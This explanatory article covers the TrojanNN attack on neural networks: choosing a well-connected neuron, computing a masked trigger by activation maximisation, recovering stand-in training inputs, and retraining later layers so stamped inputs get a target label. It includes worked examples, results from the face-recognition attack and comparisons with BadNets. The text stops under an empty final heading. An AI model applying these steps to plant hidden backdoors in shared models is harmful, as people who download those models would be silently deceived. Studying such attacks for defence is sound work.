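# Trojaning a neural network with a trigger computed from its own neurons

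## What is this attack, and what does the attacker need?

A trojaning attack deliberately changes a trained neural network, leaving its ordinary behaviour almost intact but adding a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input carries a particular pattern. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) introduced the attack described here, which later papers commonly call TrojanNN, and demonstrated it on face recognition.

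Liu and colleagues took VGG-FACE, a freely available network that matches a photograph to one of 2,622 people. The original network recognised the actors A.J. Buckley and Abigail Breslin with high confidence. Jennifer Lopez and Ridley Scott are not among the 2,622, so it misidentified them as Jenn Brown and Jim Beaver, with confidence of only 0.33 and 0.05. Liu and colleagues then altered the network and computed a small semi-transparent rectangle to act as the trigger. When they stamped it on photographs of Lopez, Scott and Breslin, the altered network identified all three as Buckley with high confidence, up to 0.99. It still identified Buckley and Breslin correctly in unstamped photographs.

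Breslin's case is the most informative because the stamp changed a correct, high-confidence prediction. For Lopez and Scott, it only had to change a low-confidence one.

The rectangle is the trigger, a photograph that carries it is a stamped input, and "A.J. Buckley" is the target label, the answer the attacker wants for every stamped input. The change to the network that makes the trigger work is the implant. Many writers call it a trojan or a backdoor, and Liu's doctoral dissertation, *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, uses the two words interchangeably.

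### Networks, neurons and gradient descent

VGG-FACE is a classifier. It takes the pixel values of a photograph and returns one number for each possible label, which users read as a probability. The label with the highest number is the network's answer, and that number is the confidence.

Between input and output lie the layers, 38 of them in VGG-FACE, with about 15 million neurons in all. A neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies each number that arrives from the preceding layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function φ:

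activation = φ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

The result is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. The designer chooses the number of layers, their sizes and the function φ. Everything the network has learned is in the weights and constants. This helps an attacker, because an analyst who suspects a trojan in ordinary software can read the code, but reading millions of weights and constants reveals hardly anything about what each one does.

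Training is the search for good weights. The trainer runs inputs with known labels through the network and measures, with a loss function L, how far the outputs fall from the right answers. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. The trainer repeats this many times over many inputs.

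But the output depends on the input as well as on the weights, and the same calculus applies to both. Someone who holds the weights fixed can ask how a neuron's activation would change if one pixel became a little brighter. So it is possible to pick a neuron, pick a value v that it should reach, define the cost C = (v − activation)², and adjust the input instead:

x ← x − η · ∂C/∂x

Suppose a neuron's activation is its weight times its input, with weight 2, input 1 and a desired activation of 10. Training would raise the weight and leave the input alone, whereas generating a trigger keeps the weight at 2 and changes the input. The gradient of the cost with respect to the input is −2 · 2 · (10 − 2) = −32, so with η = 0.1 the input moves from 1 to 4.2 and the activation from 2 to 8.4. One more step takes the input to 4.84 and the activation to 9.68. In a real network, the same procedure runs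 through many layers and adjusts thousands of pixels at once.

Model inversion means computing an input that makes a chosen part of a model respond strongly. TrojanNN relies on it twice, on an internal neuron to obtain the trigger and on the output neurons to obtain data for retraining.

### Measuring the attack

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unstamped inputs that a model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of stamped inputs that the model classifies as the target label. Judging the attack requires both numbers. A network that labeled every photograph "A.J. Buckley" would have a 100% attack success rate, but its clean accuracy would be one in 2,622 on a test set with equally many pictures of each person. An untouched network would keep all its clean accuracy, with an attack success rate near zero.

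Liu and colleagues measured both on original data, which came with each attacked model. They also measured the attack success rate on external data, which was similar but came from another source and which nobody had used to train or test the model.

### What the attacker has, and what the attacker lacks

In the slides from their conference talk, Liu and colleagues give the threat model, the set of assumptions about the attacker's powers. The attacker has the model's structure and parameters but no access to the training phase or the training data.

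An attacker who has the network's structure and parameters can run it, compute gradients through it and overwrite its weights. Lacking the training data is the harder part, since retraining a network normally takes examples. Liu and colleagues assume the attacker lacks this data because organisations that publish a trained model usually withhold its training data for privacy or copyright reasons. The attacker may still use other, public data. In the face attack, model inversion started from an average of many faces from an unrelated public dataset.

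An ordinary laptop without a graphics processor has enough computing power for the attack. Liu and colleagues used one to attack five networks, which were built for face recognition, speech recognition, age estimation, judging whether a sentence is positive, and steering a simulated car. They give the time needed as "minutes to hours" in the abstract, and four of the five attacks took between just under two hours and about seven. The attack on the face recognition network took about 5,230 minutes, more than three and a half days, nearly all of it spent recovering training inputs for the network's 2,622 labels. That is still short compared with the weeks or months it can take to train a large network from scratch.

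The attacker also needs someone to adopt the altered copy and a way to get the trigger into its input, neither of which more computing can provide. Liu and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company publishes a neural network for self-driving cars, and an attacker downloads it, alters it so that the car makes a U-turn at a special roadside sign, and republishes it. They did not test the republishing step. For security and ethical reasons, they did not upload their altered models to the public model-sharing site where they had found two of the originals. They also did not test the stamp on a person in front of a camera. Their released code adds it to image files.

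### Why somebody might adopt the altered copy

Many users lack the time, data and hardware to train a neural network, so they download trained models. In their talk, Liu and colleagues pointed to Mozilla's DeepSpeech, a speech recognition model downloaded more than 16,000 times in two months. They also noted that no mechanism existed for validating a neural network.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of pre-trained models, with 39 entries on a wiki. An attacker could edit the wiki to add a model or redirect an existing link. Twenty-two of the linked description pages listed no hash, the short fingerprint that lets a user check that a file is the one its publisher posted. One well-known model did not match its listed hash, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspect that someone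 updated the model and forgot to update the hash, but few people seem to have been checking. A hash would not have helped against TrojanNN's most direct route, because an attacker who publishes an altered copy under a new entry can publish a valid hash with it.

The collections have since grown much larger. Hugging Face, now the central site for sharing models, hosted around 2.1 million in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026). Developers' habits have improved less. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had publicly flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 of them referenced in the code of open-source projects, and in the recurring patterns of code around these models they found no check of where a model came from.

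The flags in that study concern files that can run hostile code and networks with a tampered architecture, not retrained weights. The study is therefore evidence of how carelessly people load models, but it doesn't estimate how many models with a TrojanNN-style implant are in circulation. Such a model would probably be harder to flag, since it differs from the original model only in its weights.

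### How it differs from BadNets and from adversarial examples

*BadNets* is also the name of an attack, the best-known way of planting a backdoor and the usual point of comparison for TrojanNN. In Gu and colleagues' account, the attacker controls the training, because the victim either outsources it to the attacker or downloads a model the attacker has trained. The attacker poisons the training set by adding copies of some of the images, with a trigger on each copy and a label of the attacker's choice, and then trains the network on the mixture. With a single bright pixel as the trigger, a network for reading handwritten digits gave the attacker's answer on at least 99.91% of images with the trigger, while its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. A network for American traffic signs classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a picture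 of a yellow square on them, and it made the same mistake on a photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it.

A BadNets attacker can use almost any pattern as a trigger, because training on poisoned data teaches the network to detect it. When Gu and colleagues looked inside their traffic-sign networks, they found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last layer that picks out visual features) that became active only when the trigger was present. A TrojanNN attacker has no training data with which to build such neurons from scratch, so the attack finds a neuron that already exists in the finished network and computes a trigger that activates it.

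An attacker who uses adversarial examples exploits a weakness that training left in the network, whereas a trojaning attacker changes the network to create a new one. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) shows that a hardly perceptible change to an image can make a network nobody has tampered with misclassify it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes such inputs as ordinary examples with small, intentionally worst-case perturbations, to which the network gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

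The TrojanNN attack differs from earlier perturbation attacks because it alters the network's weights. Its trigger has little effect on an unaltered network: when Liu and colleagues stamped it on photographs and gave them to a gender classifier built from a clean age-estimation network, accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 74.8%. Liu and colleagues instead emphasize two other differences, both of which they overstate. They write that their attack produces a chosen answer rather than just an error, and that one trigger works on any input, while earlier attackers had to craft a separate perturbation for each. But they cite an earlier attack by Sharif and colleagues that also produced a chosen answer, by letting a person impersonate someone else to a face recognition network. And by 2016 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found universal perturbations, single patterns that cause a network to misclassify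 many different images.

### Where the attack came from

The idea of a trojan inside a neural network is older than either attack. Geigel (2013) used a compromised dataset and modified code to train a network whose weights encoded a malicious software payload, such as a command to delete files. A specific input caused the surrounding program to interpret the data as that payload. TrojanNN only makes the network give a wrong answer, and the attacker does not need to interfere with the original training.

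Liu, Ma and colleagues (2017) first released *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* as a Purdue University technical report. *BadNets* appeared the same year, and neither team cites the other. Later researchers usually cite the version of the Trojaning paper that appeared in February 2018 at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in San Diego.

The 2017 and 2018 versions of the paper describe the same method, in which the attacker retrains the model on inputs recovered from the model itself. In the abstract and conclusion of the 2017 report, Liu and colleagues write that they retrain with "external datasets", which they change to "reverse engineered training data" in 2018. Both method sections describe the same recovery procedure, and both versions give the same average results to the second decimal. The files that Liu and colleagues released confirm that they used recovered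 inputs for the face, speech and age networks, because the files include those datasets, labelled as the ones used in the retraining phase. The 2018 paper adds a variant in which the attacker also retrains on the original public dataset to beat the original model's score on it.

The basic attack has three steps. First, the attacker picks a well-connected neuron inside the network and computes a trigger that strongly excites it. Next, the attacker recovers a stand-in training input for each label from the network. Finally, the attacker retrains the layers after the chosen neuron on two versions of each input, one plain with its own label and one stamped with the trigger and given the target label.

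## How are the internal neurons chosen and the trigger computed?

The attacker first chooses a trigger mask and a layer of the network. The mask is a grid the same size as the input, with a 1 at every position the trigger may occupy and a 0 everywhere else. The ones can form a square, a ring or a company logo. The attacker will select a neuron from the chosen layer, and that neuron will later link the trigger to the target label.

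The attacker wants a neuron that a pattern inside the mask can push to an unusually high activation. A neuron's effect on the next layer is its activation times a weight, so raising the weight by 0.01 adds 1 to the next layer's sum if the activation is 100, but changing the weight has no effect if the activation is 0.

Liu and colleagues found that some neurons were unsuitable for computing a trigger because their activation stayed far from the target value even after a very large number of iterations. These neurons had smaller weights connecting them to the neighbouring layers than other neurons did, so Liu and colleagues looked for a selection rule that would avoid them.

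### The selection rule

For each neuron t in the chosen layer, the attacker adds up the absolute values of the weights on its incoming connections, then takes the neuron with the largest total:

selected neuron = argmaxₜ Σⱼ |w(j,t)|

Here w(j,t) is the weight on the connection from neuron j in the preceding layer to neuron t. Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative weights from cancelling out. This total is called the L1 norm of the incoming weights, and *Sensitive Samples Revisited* (Docena, Wahl and colleagues, 2021), a study of how to detect tampered networks, restates the rule in those terms. The attacker can apply the rule using only the weights, without running the network or having any data.

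Small weights limit how much a trigger can raise a neuron's activation. If each value from the preceding layer can change by at most 1, the neuron's weighted sum can rise by at most Σⱼ |w(j,t)|, and only if every value changes by the full amount in the direction that raises the sum. A neuron with a hundred incoming weights of 0.001 can therefore gain at most 0.1, while one with a hundred weights of 0.5 can gain 50. Because the attacker holds the weights fixed while computing the trigger, no trigger will bring the first neuron near an activation of 10.

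Small weights also slow the search down. By the chain rule, the gradient of the activation with respect to a pixel x is

∂activation/∂x = φ′ · Σⱼ w(j,t) · ∂aⱼ/∂x

where aⱼ is the activation of neuron j in the preceding layer and φ′ is the slope of the neuron's non-linear function. Every term contains one of the incoming weights, so if they are all tiny, the gradient usually is too. Liu and colleagues suggest another reason, which is compatible with this one: a poorly connected neuron may serve to pick out some special feature that has very little to do with the region under the mask.

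The total is only an upper limit, and a neuron with a high total can still be hard to excite. A common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the preceding layer uses it, none of the incoming numbers can be negative. A negative weight can then only lower the neuron's weighted sum, yet it adds as much to the total as a positive weight of the same size. A neuron whose incoming weights were all large and negative would have a high total, but its weighted sum could never rise above its constant *b*.

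Liu and colleagues mention a different weakness, which is that the weights entering one layer may not reflect how well a neuron is connected overall. In principle, the attacker might have to combine weights across several layers, but they found that one layer was good enough in practice. The rule also leaves out the outgoing weights, although the unresponsive neurons had small outgoing weights too. This probably matters less, since the attacker retrains those weights anyway.

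### The trigger algorithm

Once the neuron is chosen, the attacker ignores everything after its layer and treats the rest of the network as a function f from the input x to the activation of the selected neuron. The search then runs as follows:

1. Fill the positions inside the mask with random values and set every other position to zero.
2. Compute the activation f(x) and the cost C = (v − f(x))², where v is the target value for the activation.
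3. Compute the gradient ∂C/∂x, which has one entry for every position in the input.
4. Multiply the gradient by the mask M, position by position, so that every entry outside the mask becomes zero.
5. Take a step of size η against the masked gradient: x ← x − η · (M ∘ ∂C/∂x), where ∘ stands for the position-by-position product.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the cost has fallen to a chosen threshold or the number of iterations has reached a chosen limit.

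The values inside the mask at the end are the trigger.

The target value can be far higher than the neuron will ever reach. Liu and colleagues explain the algorithm with an example in which the mask has the shape of the Apple logo and the selected neuron has an activation of 0.1 when the logo is plain. They set the target at 100. The search stopped at its iteration limit with an activation of 10, which they considered large enough. The squared error was still (100 − 10)² = 8,100, so a target this high just makes the search raise the activation as far as it can within the iteration limit.

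This is the quick part of the attack. On the laptop that Liu and colleagues used, it took 12.7 minutes for VGG-FACE and less than three minutes for each of the other four networks.

Because everything outside the mask stays at zero, the search does not involve any photograph. The attacker gets one pattern that excites the neuron by itself and can stamp it on any image. On a real photograph, the rest of the picture still feeds into the neuron and can raise or lower its activation, so the trigger works reliably only if its own contribution is large in comparison. Liu and colleagues say that confining the search to the mask makes the inputs outside it have little impact on the selected neuron, but that doesn't follow from the algorithm, which leaves the weights unchanged.

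### A worked example

For example, a neuron might receive four inputs directly, with weights (0.5, −1, 0.2, 0.1), no constant and no non-linear function. The mask covers the first two inputs. The target is 10 and the step size is 0.1. For simplicity, the search starts at zero instead of at random values.

At the start the activation is 0 and the cost is 100. The gradient of the cost is −2 · (10 − 0) times the weights, or (−10, 20, −4, −2), and masking turns it into (−10, 20, 0, 0). Subtracting a tenth of this from the input gives (1, −2, 0, 0). The activation is now 0.5 · 1 + (−1) · (−2) = 2.5.

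In the second step, the remaining distance is 7.5, so the masked gradient is (−7.5, 15, 0, 0). The input becomes (1.75, −3.5, 0, 0) and the activation becomes 4.375.

Each step removes a quarter of the remaining distance, which goes from 10 to 7.5 to 5.625. In general, each step multiplies the distance by 1 − 2η · Σw², where the sum runs over the weights under the mask and here equals 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. After 17 steps the activation is within 0.1 of the target, and the input is close to (4, −8, 0, 0). Increasing η would speed up the search until η = 0.4, which would reach the target in one step. Above 0.8, each step would overshoot by more than the last, and the search would never converge. In a real network the slope changes with the input, so the attacker cannot calculate the best step size this easily.

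Real pixels are also bounded. Ordinary image files, including the JPEG face triggers that Liu and colleagues released, store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If the inputs in the example had to stay between −1 and 1, the best possible trigger would be (1, −1), with an activation of 1.5. The search would reach that trigger after one step and then make no further progress. A real trigger can produce a much higher activation because it has thousands of pixels, and many layers lie between them and the neuron.

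### What the rule leaves out

The example also shows a limit of the selection rule, which ignores the mask's position. The neuron's total is 0.5 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.8 wherever the mask lies. But if the attacker moves the mask to the last two inputs, the first step changes the input to (0, 0, 0.4, 0.2) and raises the activation to only 0.2 · 0.4 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.1, compared with 2.5 for the original mask.

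The rule can therefore rank neurons in the wrong order. Suppose the mask again covers the first two inputs, and another neuron has weights (0.1, 0.1, 3, −3). Its total is 6.2, more than three times the original neuron's, so the rule selects it. But nearly all of its weight lies outside the mask, so the first step brings its activation to only 0.04.

Liu and colleagues write in their overview of the attack that they select neurons with a strong connection to the trigger region. However, their formula has no term for the mask, and they report the same selected neuron, number 81, for three differently shaped masks on VGG-FACE. The problem is worse in a convolutional layer, which applies one small set of weights at every position in the image. All the neurons that share those weights therefore have the same total, whether or not they lie under the mask.

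In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) object that the rule uses neither the trigger nor any model parameters. They instead rank neurons by their gradient with respect to the trigger's pixels. The rule does ignore the trigger, but it uses the incoming weights, which are model parameters.

### How much the choice of neuron mattered

Liu and colleagues compared their rule for choosing a neuron with a random choice in layer FC6 of VGG-FACE. The rule gave neuron 81, and the random choice gave a neuron numbered 13 in their text but 11 in their results table. They ran the same trigger search on both neurons and then retrained the network with each trigger.

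| | Neuron 81, selected by the rule | Randomly picked neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Activation before and after the search | 0 to 107.06 | 0 to 0 |
| Attack success rate on original data | 91.6% | 47.4% |
| Attack success rate on external data | 100% | 99.7% |
| Clean accuracy on original data | 71.7% | 57.3% |

The unaltered network had a clean accuracy of about 78%, so the implant lowered it by about 6 percentage points with neuron 81 and about 21 with the other neuron.

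On external data, which showed people the network had not been trained to recognize, the trigger worked on 99.7% of stamped photographs even though the random neuron did not respond to it at all. Retraining must have linked the target label to the trigger through other neurons. The network had no confident answer to override for these people, as with Jennifer Lopez and Ridley Scott. The same trigger failed more than half the time on people the network had been trained to recognize. An attacker can therefore get a trigger that works on some images without a responsive neuron, but needs one to override confident answers and to limit the loss of clean accuracy.

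It isn't clear why the random neuron stayed at exactly 0. Weak connections are one possible cause. Another is the rectified linear unit, whose slope is zero wherever its input is negative. If the neuron started there, gradient descent would have no gradient to follow, and the "trigger" would be the random pattern from the first step. But neuron 81 also started at 0, so a starting value of 0 cannot by itself have blocked the search.

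The comparison also uses only one neuron on each side. It shows that a neuron the trigger can excite is much better than one it cannot, but not that the neuron with the highest total is better than the one with the tenth highest, or than one with a modest total concentrated under the mask.

### One neuron or several

The algorithm also accepts several neurons, each with its own target value. The cost is then the sum of the squared differences between the neurons' values and their targets. The gradients for different neurons may change the same pixel in opposite directions. For example, one neuron might have weights (0.5, −1) on the two pixels under the mask and another (−0.5, 1), both with a target of 10. Any change that raises one neuron's value lowers the other's by the same amount. If both pixels start at zero, the gradients cancel exactly and the search never changes the input.

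On VGG-FACE, Liu and colleagues found that using more neurons made the attack worse. With one neuron, the attack success rate on original data was 86.8% and clean accuracy was 71.7%. With two neurons, the figures were 81.3% and 71.5%, and with all the neurons in the layer, they were 53.4% and 62.2%. They attribute this to larger sets including more neurons that are hard to excite.

In the speech recognition network, by contrast, the attack succeeded 100% of the time whether Liu and colleagues used one neuron, two or the whole layer, and clean accuracy fell only from 97.0% to 96.8%. They attribute this to the network's smaller size and to most of its neurons being easy to excite. This fits their explanation for VGG-FACE, that the number of neurons matters less than how many of them the trigger can excite.

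### Why middle layers worked best

Liu and colleagues repeated the attack on the face recognition network with neurons from five layers, from FC7 near the output back to conv4_1. The attack worked best with neurons from the middle of that range, and the speech network showed a similar pattern. They attribute this pattern to a trade-off between how much of the trigger reaches a neuron and how much of the network is left to retrain.

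A neuron in an early convolutional layer responds to only a small patch of the image. In VGG-FACE, whose filters measure 3 by 3 pixels, a neuron in the second convolutional layer depends on a 5-by-5 patch. A 60-by-60 trigger, the size Warnecke and colleagues used when they followed the original face attack, has 3,600 pixels, so more than 99% of it would be wasted on that neuron.

The patch grows with depth. By conv4_1, the eighth convolutional layer, it measures 60 by 60 pixels, as large as the trigger. For most neurons in that layer, though, the patch only partly overlaps the mask. Small patch size is therefore a weaker explanation for conv4_1 than for earlier layers. Neurons in a fully connected layer such as FC6 receive input from the whole image, so every part of the trigger can contribute.

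The attacker retrains only the layers after the selected neuron. The closer that neuron is to the output, the fewer weights remain for linking it to the target label while preserving the network's other answers. If the attacker chose an output neuron, there would be no later layer to retrain. Choosing a neuron in an early layer leaves plenty of weights, but retraining them all takes much longer.

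The layer that Liu and colleagues chose is only loosely a "middle" layer. The face triggers they released come from FC6, which has only two more layers of weights, FC7 and FC8, between it and the output. FC6 is in the middle of the layers they compared but near the end of the network. They also note that the best layer depends on each model's structure and parameters, so an attacker facing a new network would have to try several.

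### Activation maximisation

The trigger algorithm adapts a technique for finding out what neurons respond to. That technique descends from a 1950s experiment in which Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex. They found a cell that fired strongly at edges with a particular orientation, as *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) recounts. Liu and colleagues draw on the same idea when they compare their trigger to an input, found by scanning a person's brain, that subconsciously excites that person.

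With an artificial neuron, the obvious equivalent is to run many images through the network and look at the ones that excite it most. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, pointed out that this leaves the researcher guessing how many images to keep and what they have in common. They proposed computing the image instead, by holding the weights fixed and moving the input along the gradient of the neuron's activation. They called this activation maximisation:

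x* = argmax h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the activation and ρ fixes the size of the input. Without that constraint, a larger input could keep raising the activation indefinitely. For a neuron in the first layer, whose weighted sum is linear in the input, the best pattern is proportional to the neuron's weights. The worked example above has the same solution within the mask, where the search ends near (4, −8), eight times the weights (0.5, −1).

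TrojanNN minimises the squared distance between an activation f(x) and its target v, whereas Erhan and colleagues maximise the activation. The two searches move in the same direction while the activation is below its target, because the gradient of TrojanNN's cost is −2(v − f(x)) times the gradient of the activation. In that range, the target affects only the length of the step. TrojanNN's main addition is the mask, which replaces Erhan and colleagues' way of keeping the pattern small.

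Erhan and colleagues tested whether the search's random starting point matters. In networks trained on handwritten digits and small patches of natural images, they started the search for each neuron from nine random inputs. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern and similar activations, which surprised them because the mathematics doesn't guarantee it. If this carries over to larger networks, an attacker loses little by running the search only once.

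They also found that most patterns they computed were fairly specific to the target neuron. Nguyen and colleagues describe exceptions in a later image classifier, where a pattern computed for one neuron can excite another neuron in the same layer even more. For instance, maximising the output for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the output for "impala", a similar-looking antelope. A trigger for neuron 81 may likewise excite some of its neighbours. This need not hinder the attacker, because retraining can use those neurons as well.

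Several limitations of activation maximisation trouble researchers who want to understand a network but don't matter to an attacker. Without further constraints, the method often produces high-frequency noise that people can't recognise, and much of the later research tries to make the images smoother and more natural. Such noise can still serve as a trigger, which only has to excite its neuron. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, also criticise earlier techniques for assuming that each neuron detects only one type of feature, but an attacker needs only one pattern that works.

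The limit on pixel values is harder on the attacker, whose trigger has to fit into a real image file. When Erhan and colleagues kept their patterns for handwritten digits within the range of real pixels, the results got worse, so they dropped the limit. They could do this because their pictures were meant only for study.

Researchers still use activation maximization for its original purpose, for example in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025). TrojanNN uses it to compute the trigger, and the script that does this in the released code has a name beginning with "act_max". According to Liu and colleagues' instructions, the same script also recovers the training inputs if the attacker points it at the output layer, FC8, and disables the lines that mask the gradient.

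## How is the model retrained without its original training data?

The trigger excites the selected neuron, but in the original network that neuron has no special link to the target label. Retraining has to create the link without changing the network's other outputs, so the attacker needs examples of inputs the network already classifies correctly. Liu and colleagues get these examples from the network itself by computing, for each label, an input that the network assigns to that label with confidence close to 1.

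### Recovering an input for each label

The search uses the trigger algorithm with four changes. It starts from random values across the whole input or, for faces, from the average of many public photographs. It targets an output neuron and minimizes the loss C = (1 − p)², where p is the network's confidence in the chosen label. It uses no mask, so every pixel can change. After each gradient descent step, the attacker smooths the image.

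If the model initially gives the average face a confidence of 0.1 for the label, the squared error is 0.81. It falls to 0.0001 when the confidence reaches 0.99. An average face is a better start than random values because it already has eyes, a nose and a mouth in roughly the right places, so the search has less to change.

The loop condition in the published pseudocode is "cost < t", where t is the threshold, but it should be "cost > t". As printed, with a threshold of 0.01 and a starting cost of 0.81, the search would end before the first step, and every label would receive the same unchanged average face. Liu and colleagues can't have run it this way, since retraining on one picture with 2,622 different labels would ruin the network. Their 2017 report had the same mistake in the trigger algorithm, and in 2018 they corrected only the trigger algorithm.

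The recovered image usually looks nothing like the person whose label it carries, because the search uses only the network's confidence to adjust the image. VGG-FACE takes 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, and reduces them to 2,622 confidences, so a vast number of different images must produce nearly the same output. The search starts from the average face and stops at the first image with a high enough confidence, which need not resemble the person.

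The method as described also assumes a classifier. The network that steers the simulated car outputs a wheel position between −1 and 1 instead of a label, and Liu and colleagues do not explain which positions they recovered inputs for.

### Smoothing

Without smoothing, the recovered images are full of sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, including scattered patches that look like noses and ears. Liu and colleagues worried that the network would pick up these differences during retraining and use them as features. They therefore replace each image x with a smoother image y that minimises

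E + λV

E is half the squared distance between the two images, and V measures the variation between neighbouring pixels in the new one:

E = ½ Σ (xₙ − yₙ)²

V = Σ √[(y(i+1, j) − y(i, j))² + (y(i, j+1) − y(i, j))²]

The constant λ sets how much smoothness counts. If λ is zero, the best y is x itself, and if λ is very large, the best y is a uniform grey.

The square root in V lets the method remove specks while keeping edges. In a single row of pixels, V is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbours. For example, the row (10, 10, 16, 10, 10) has a speck in the middle. With λ = 3, leaving the row unchanged gives V = 12 and a total objective of 36. The best replacement is a flat row of 11.2s, which lowers the objective to 14.4 and removes the speck. The row (10, 10, 10, 16, 16, 16) has an edge of the same height. Its best replacement is (11, 11, 11, 15, 15, 15), with an objective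 of 15, whereas flattening the row completely would give 27. The edge keeps two-thirds of its height and stays sharp. If V added up squared differences instead, the method would turn the edge into a ramp.

Liu and colleagues retrained the face network once with smoothed images and once with unsmoothed ones:

| | With smoothing | Without smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy on original data | 71.4% | 69.7% |
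| Attack success rate on original data | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| Attack success rate on external data | 100% | 100% |

The paper's text gives the loss of clean accuracy without smoothing as 2.7 percentage points, but the figures in its table differ by only 1.7 points. The table is more likely to be right. When the comparison was repeated for three trigger sizes and four degrees of transparency, smoothing raised clean accuracy in all twelve cases, by 1.4 to 2.6 points.

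Smoothing also has a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. In nine of those twelve cases, it lowered the attack success rate on original data. The largest drop was from 60.5% to 53.1%, with a half-transparent trigger covering 7% of the image. With an opaque trigger of the same size, as in the table above, the drop was 0.4 points. An attacker who wants a faint trigger might reasonably skip the smoothing.

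### The retraining set

If x is the input recovered for person B, and A is the target label, the retraining set contains x with the label B and a stamped copy of x with the label A. The retraining minimises the sum of the losses over all labels B:

L = Σ [ℓ(f(x), B) + ℓ(f(x + trigger), A)]

Here f is the network, ℓ is the loss on a single example, and "x + trigger" means x with the trigger stamped on it.

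Each pair needs both its stamped and unstamped images, because a network retrained only on stamped copies could reduce the loss to almost nothing by outputting A for every input. The two images differ only in the stamp, so the network can give them different labels only by responding to it. Liu and colleagues had first tried incremental learning, which needs no recovered inputs, but the resulting trigger usually failed on people the network had been trained to recognize.

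One input is recovered for each of VGG-FACE's 2,622 labels, and each is used both plain and stamped, so the set has 5,244 examples. Slightly more than half are labelled A: all the stamped copies and the plain image recovered for A. The set is therefore heavily skewed toward A, and only the plain images of the other people stop the network from favouring A in general.

Retraining only the layers after the selected neuron saves time and protects the trigger. The attacker computed the trigger using the weights between the pixels and the selected neuron, so if retraining changed those weights, the trigger might no longer excite the neuron.

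For a selected neuron in FC6, this leaves FC7 and FC8 to retrain, which together hold about 27.5 million weights. That is too many to train from scratch on 5,244 images, half of which are copies of the other half with the trigger stamped on them. The retraining can work only because it starts from the original weights, which already classify real photographs well, and changes them only as much as the new examples require.

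### Why an unrecognisable face can stand in for a person

FC8 gives each label a raw score z, and a final step called softmax converts the scores into confidences:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient of the loss with respect to label k's score is pₖ − yₖ, where pₖ is the network's confidence in that label and yₖ is 1 for the example's label and 0 for every other label. Suppose the network assigns a recovered image to B with a confidence of 0.99. The gradient for B's score is then −0.01. The image's stamped copy is labeled A, and if the network gives A a confidence of 0.001, the gradient for A's score is −0.999. The stamped copies therefore cause nearly all the change in the weights early in the retraining.

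If that change lowers the network's confidence for B on the plain image to 0.6, for example, the gradient grows from −0.01 to −0.4, and the next steps will restore some of B's lost score. Training on the plain image therefore helps preserve the network's original answer. The image needs a high confidence for B at the start, but it doesn't need to look like B.

Training on a recovered image of B directly preserves the network's output only for that image. It also helps preserve the output for real photographs of B only if they excite some of the same neurons in the frozen part of the network. Liu and colleagues state that recovered images work as well in training as real ones, and that networks trained on the two kinds of data have comparable accuracy, but they give no figures for that comparison. Their indirect evidence is that the retrained networks keep most of their clean accuracy on real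 data. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *DeepInspect*, ran the released attack code on VGG-FACE and obtained similar results, with a clean accuracy of 70.8% for a square trigger and 71.4% for a watermark.

Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, give better evidence that unrecognisable faces contain something real. They collected recovered faces that did not look like the intended person and gave them to other networks, trained separately on the same private photographs. Three such networks assigned between 74% and 98% of these faces to the intended person. When they paired random real faces with random identities instead, the networks assigned a face to its paired identity less than 1% of the time.

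The recovered faces must therefore contain patterns that several networks learned to associate with the same person, even though people don't see the resemblance. Ho and colleagues treat this as a form of adversarial example in which the image looks like someone else but the network's answer stays the same. They used newer recovery methods than TrojanNN's, so their result supports the explanation but doesn't test it on this attack.

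There is also evidence that high confidence isn't enough for a recovered input to stand in for real data. *Turning a Curse into a Blessing* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) uses recovered inputs to fine-tune a trojaned network and remove its backdoor. The defender, like the attacker, has to change one behaviour and preserve the rest without real data. The gradient of the loss on a single image, taken with respect to the network's weights, was at most 0.001 for 90% of real images, because training had already fitted the weights to them. It was often larger for recovered images, even ones that looked almost perfect.

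An input with a large gradient immediately starts changing the weights, even though the network already classifies it correctly. Chen, Zeng and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell quickly when they fine-tuned on such inputs. Adding a penalty on this gradient to the recovery step raised a traffic-sign network's clean accuracy after fine-tuning from 86.5% to 92.7%. Liu and colleagues' recovery step has no such penalty, which may explain part of the drop in clean accuracy that their attack causes.

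### How the weights change

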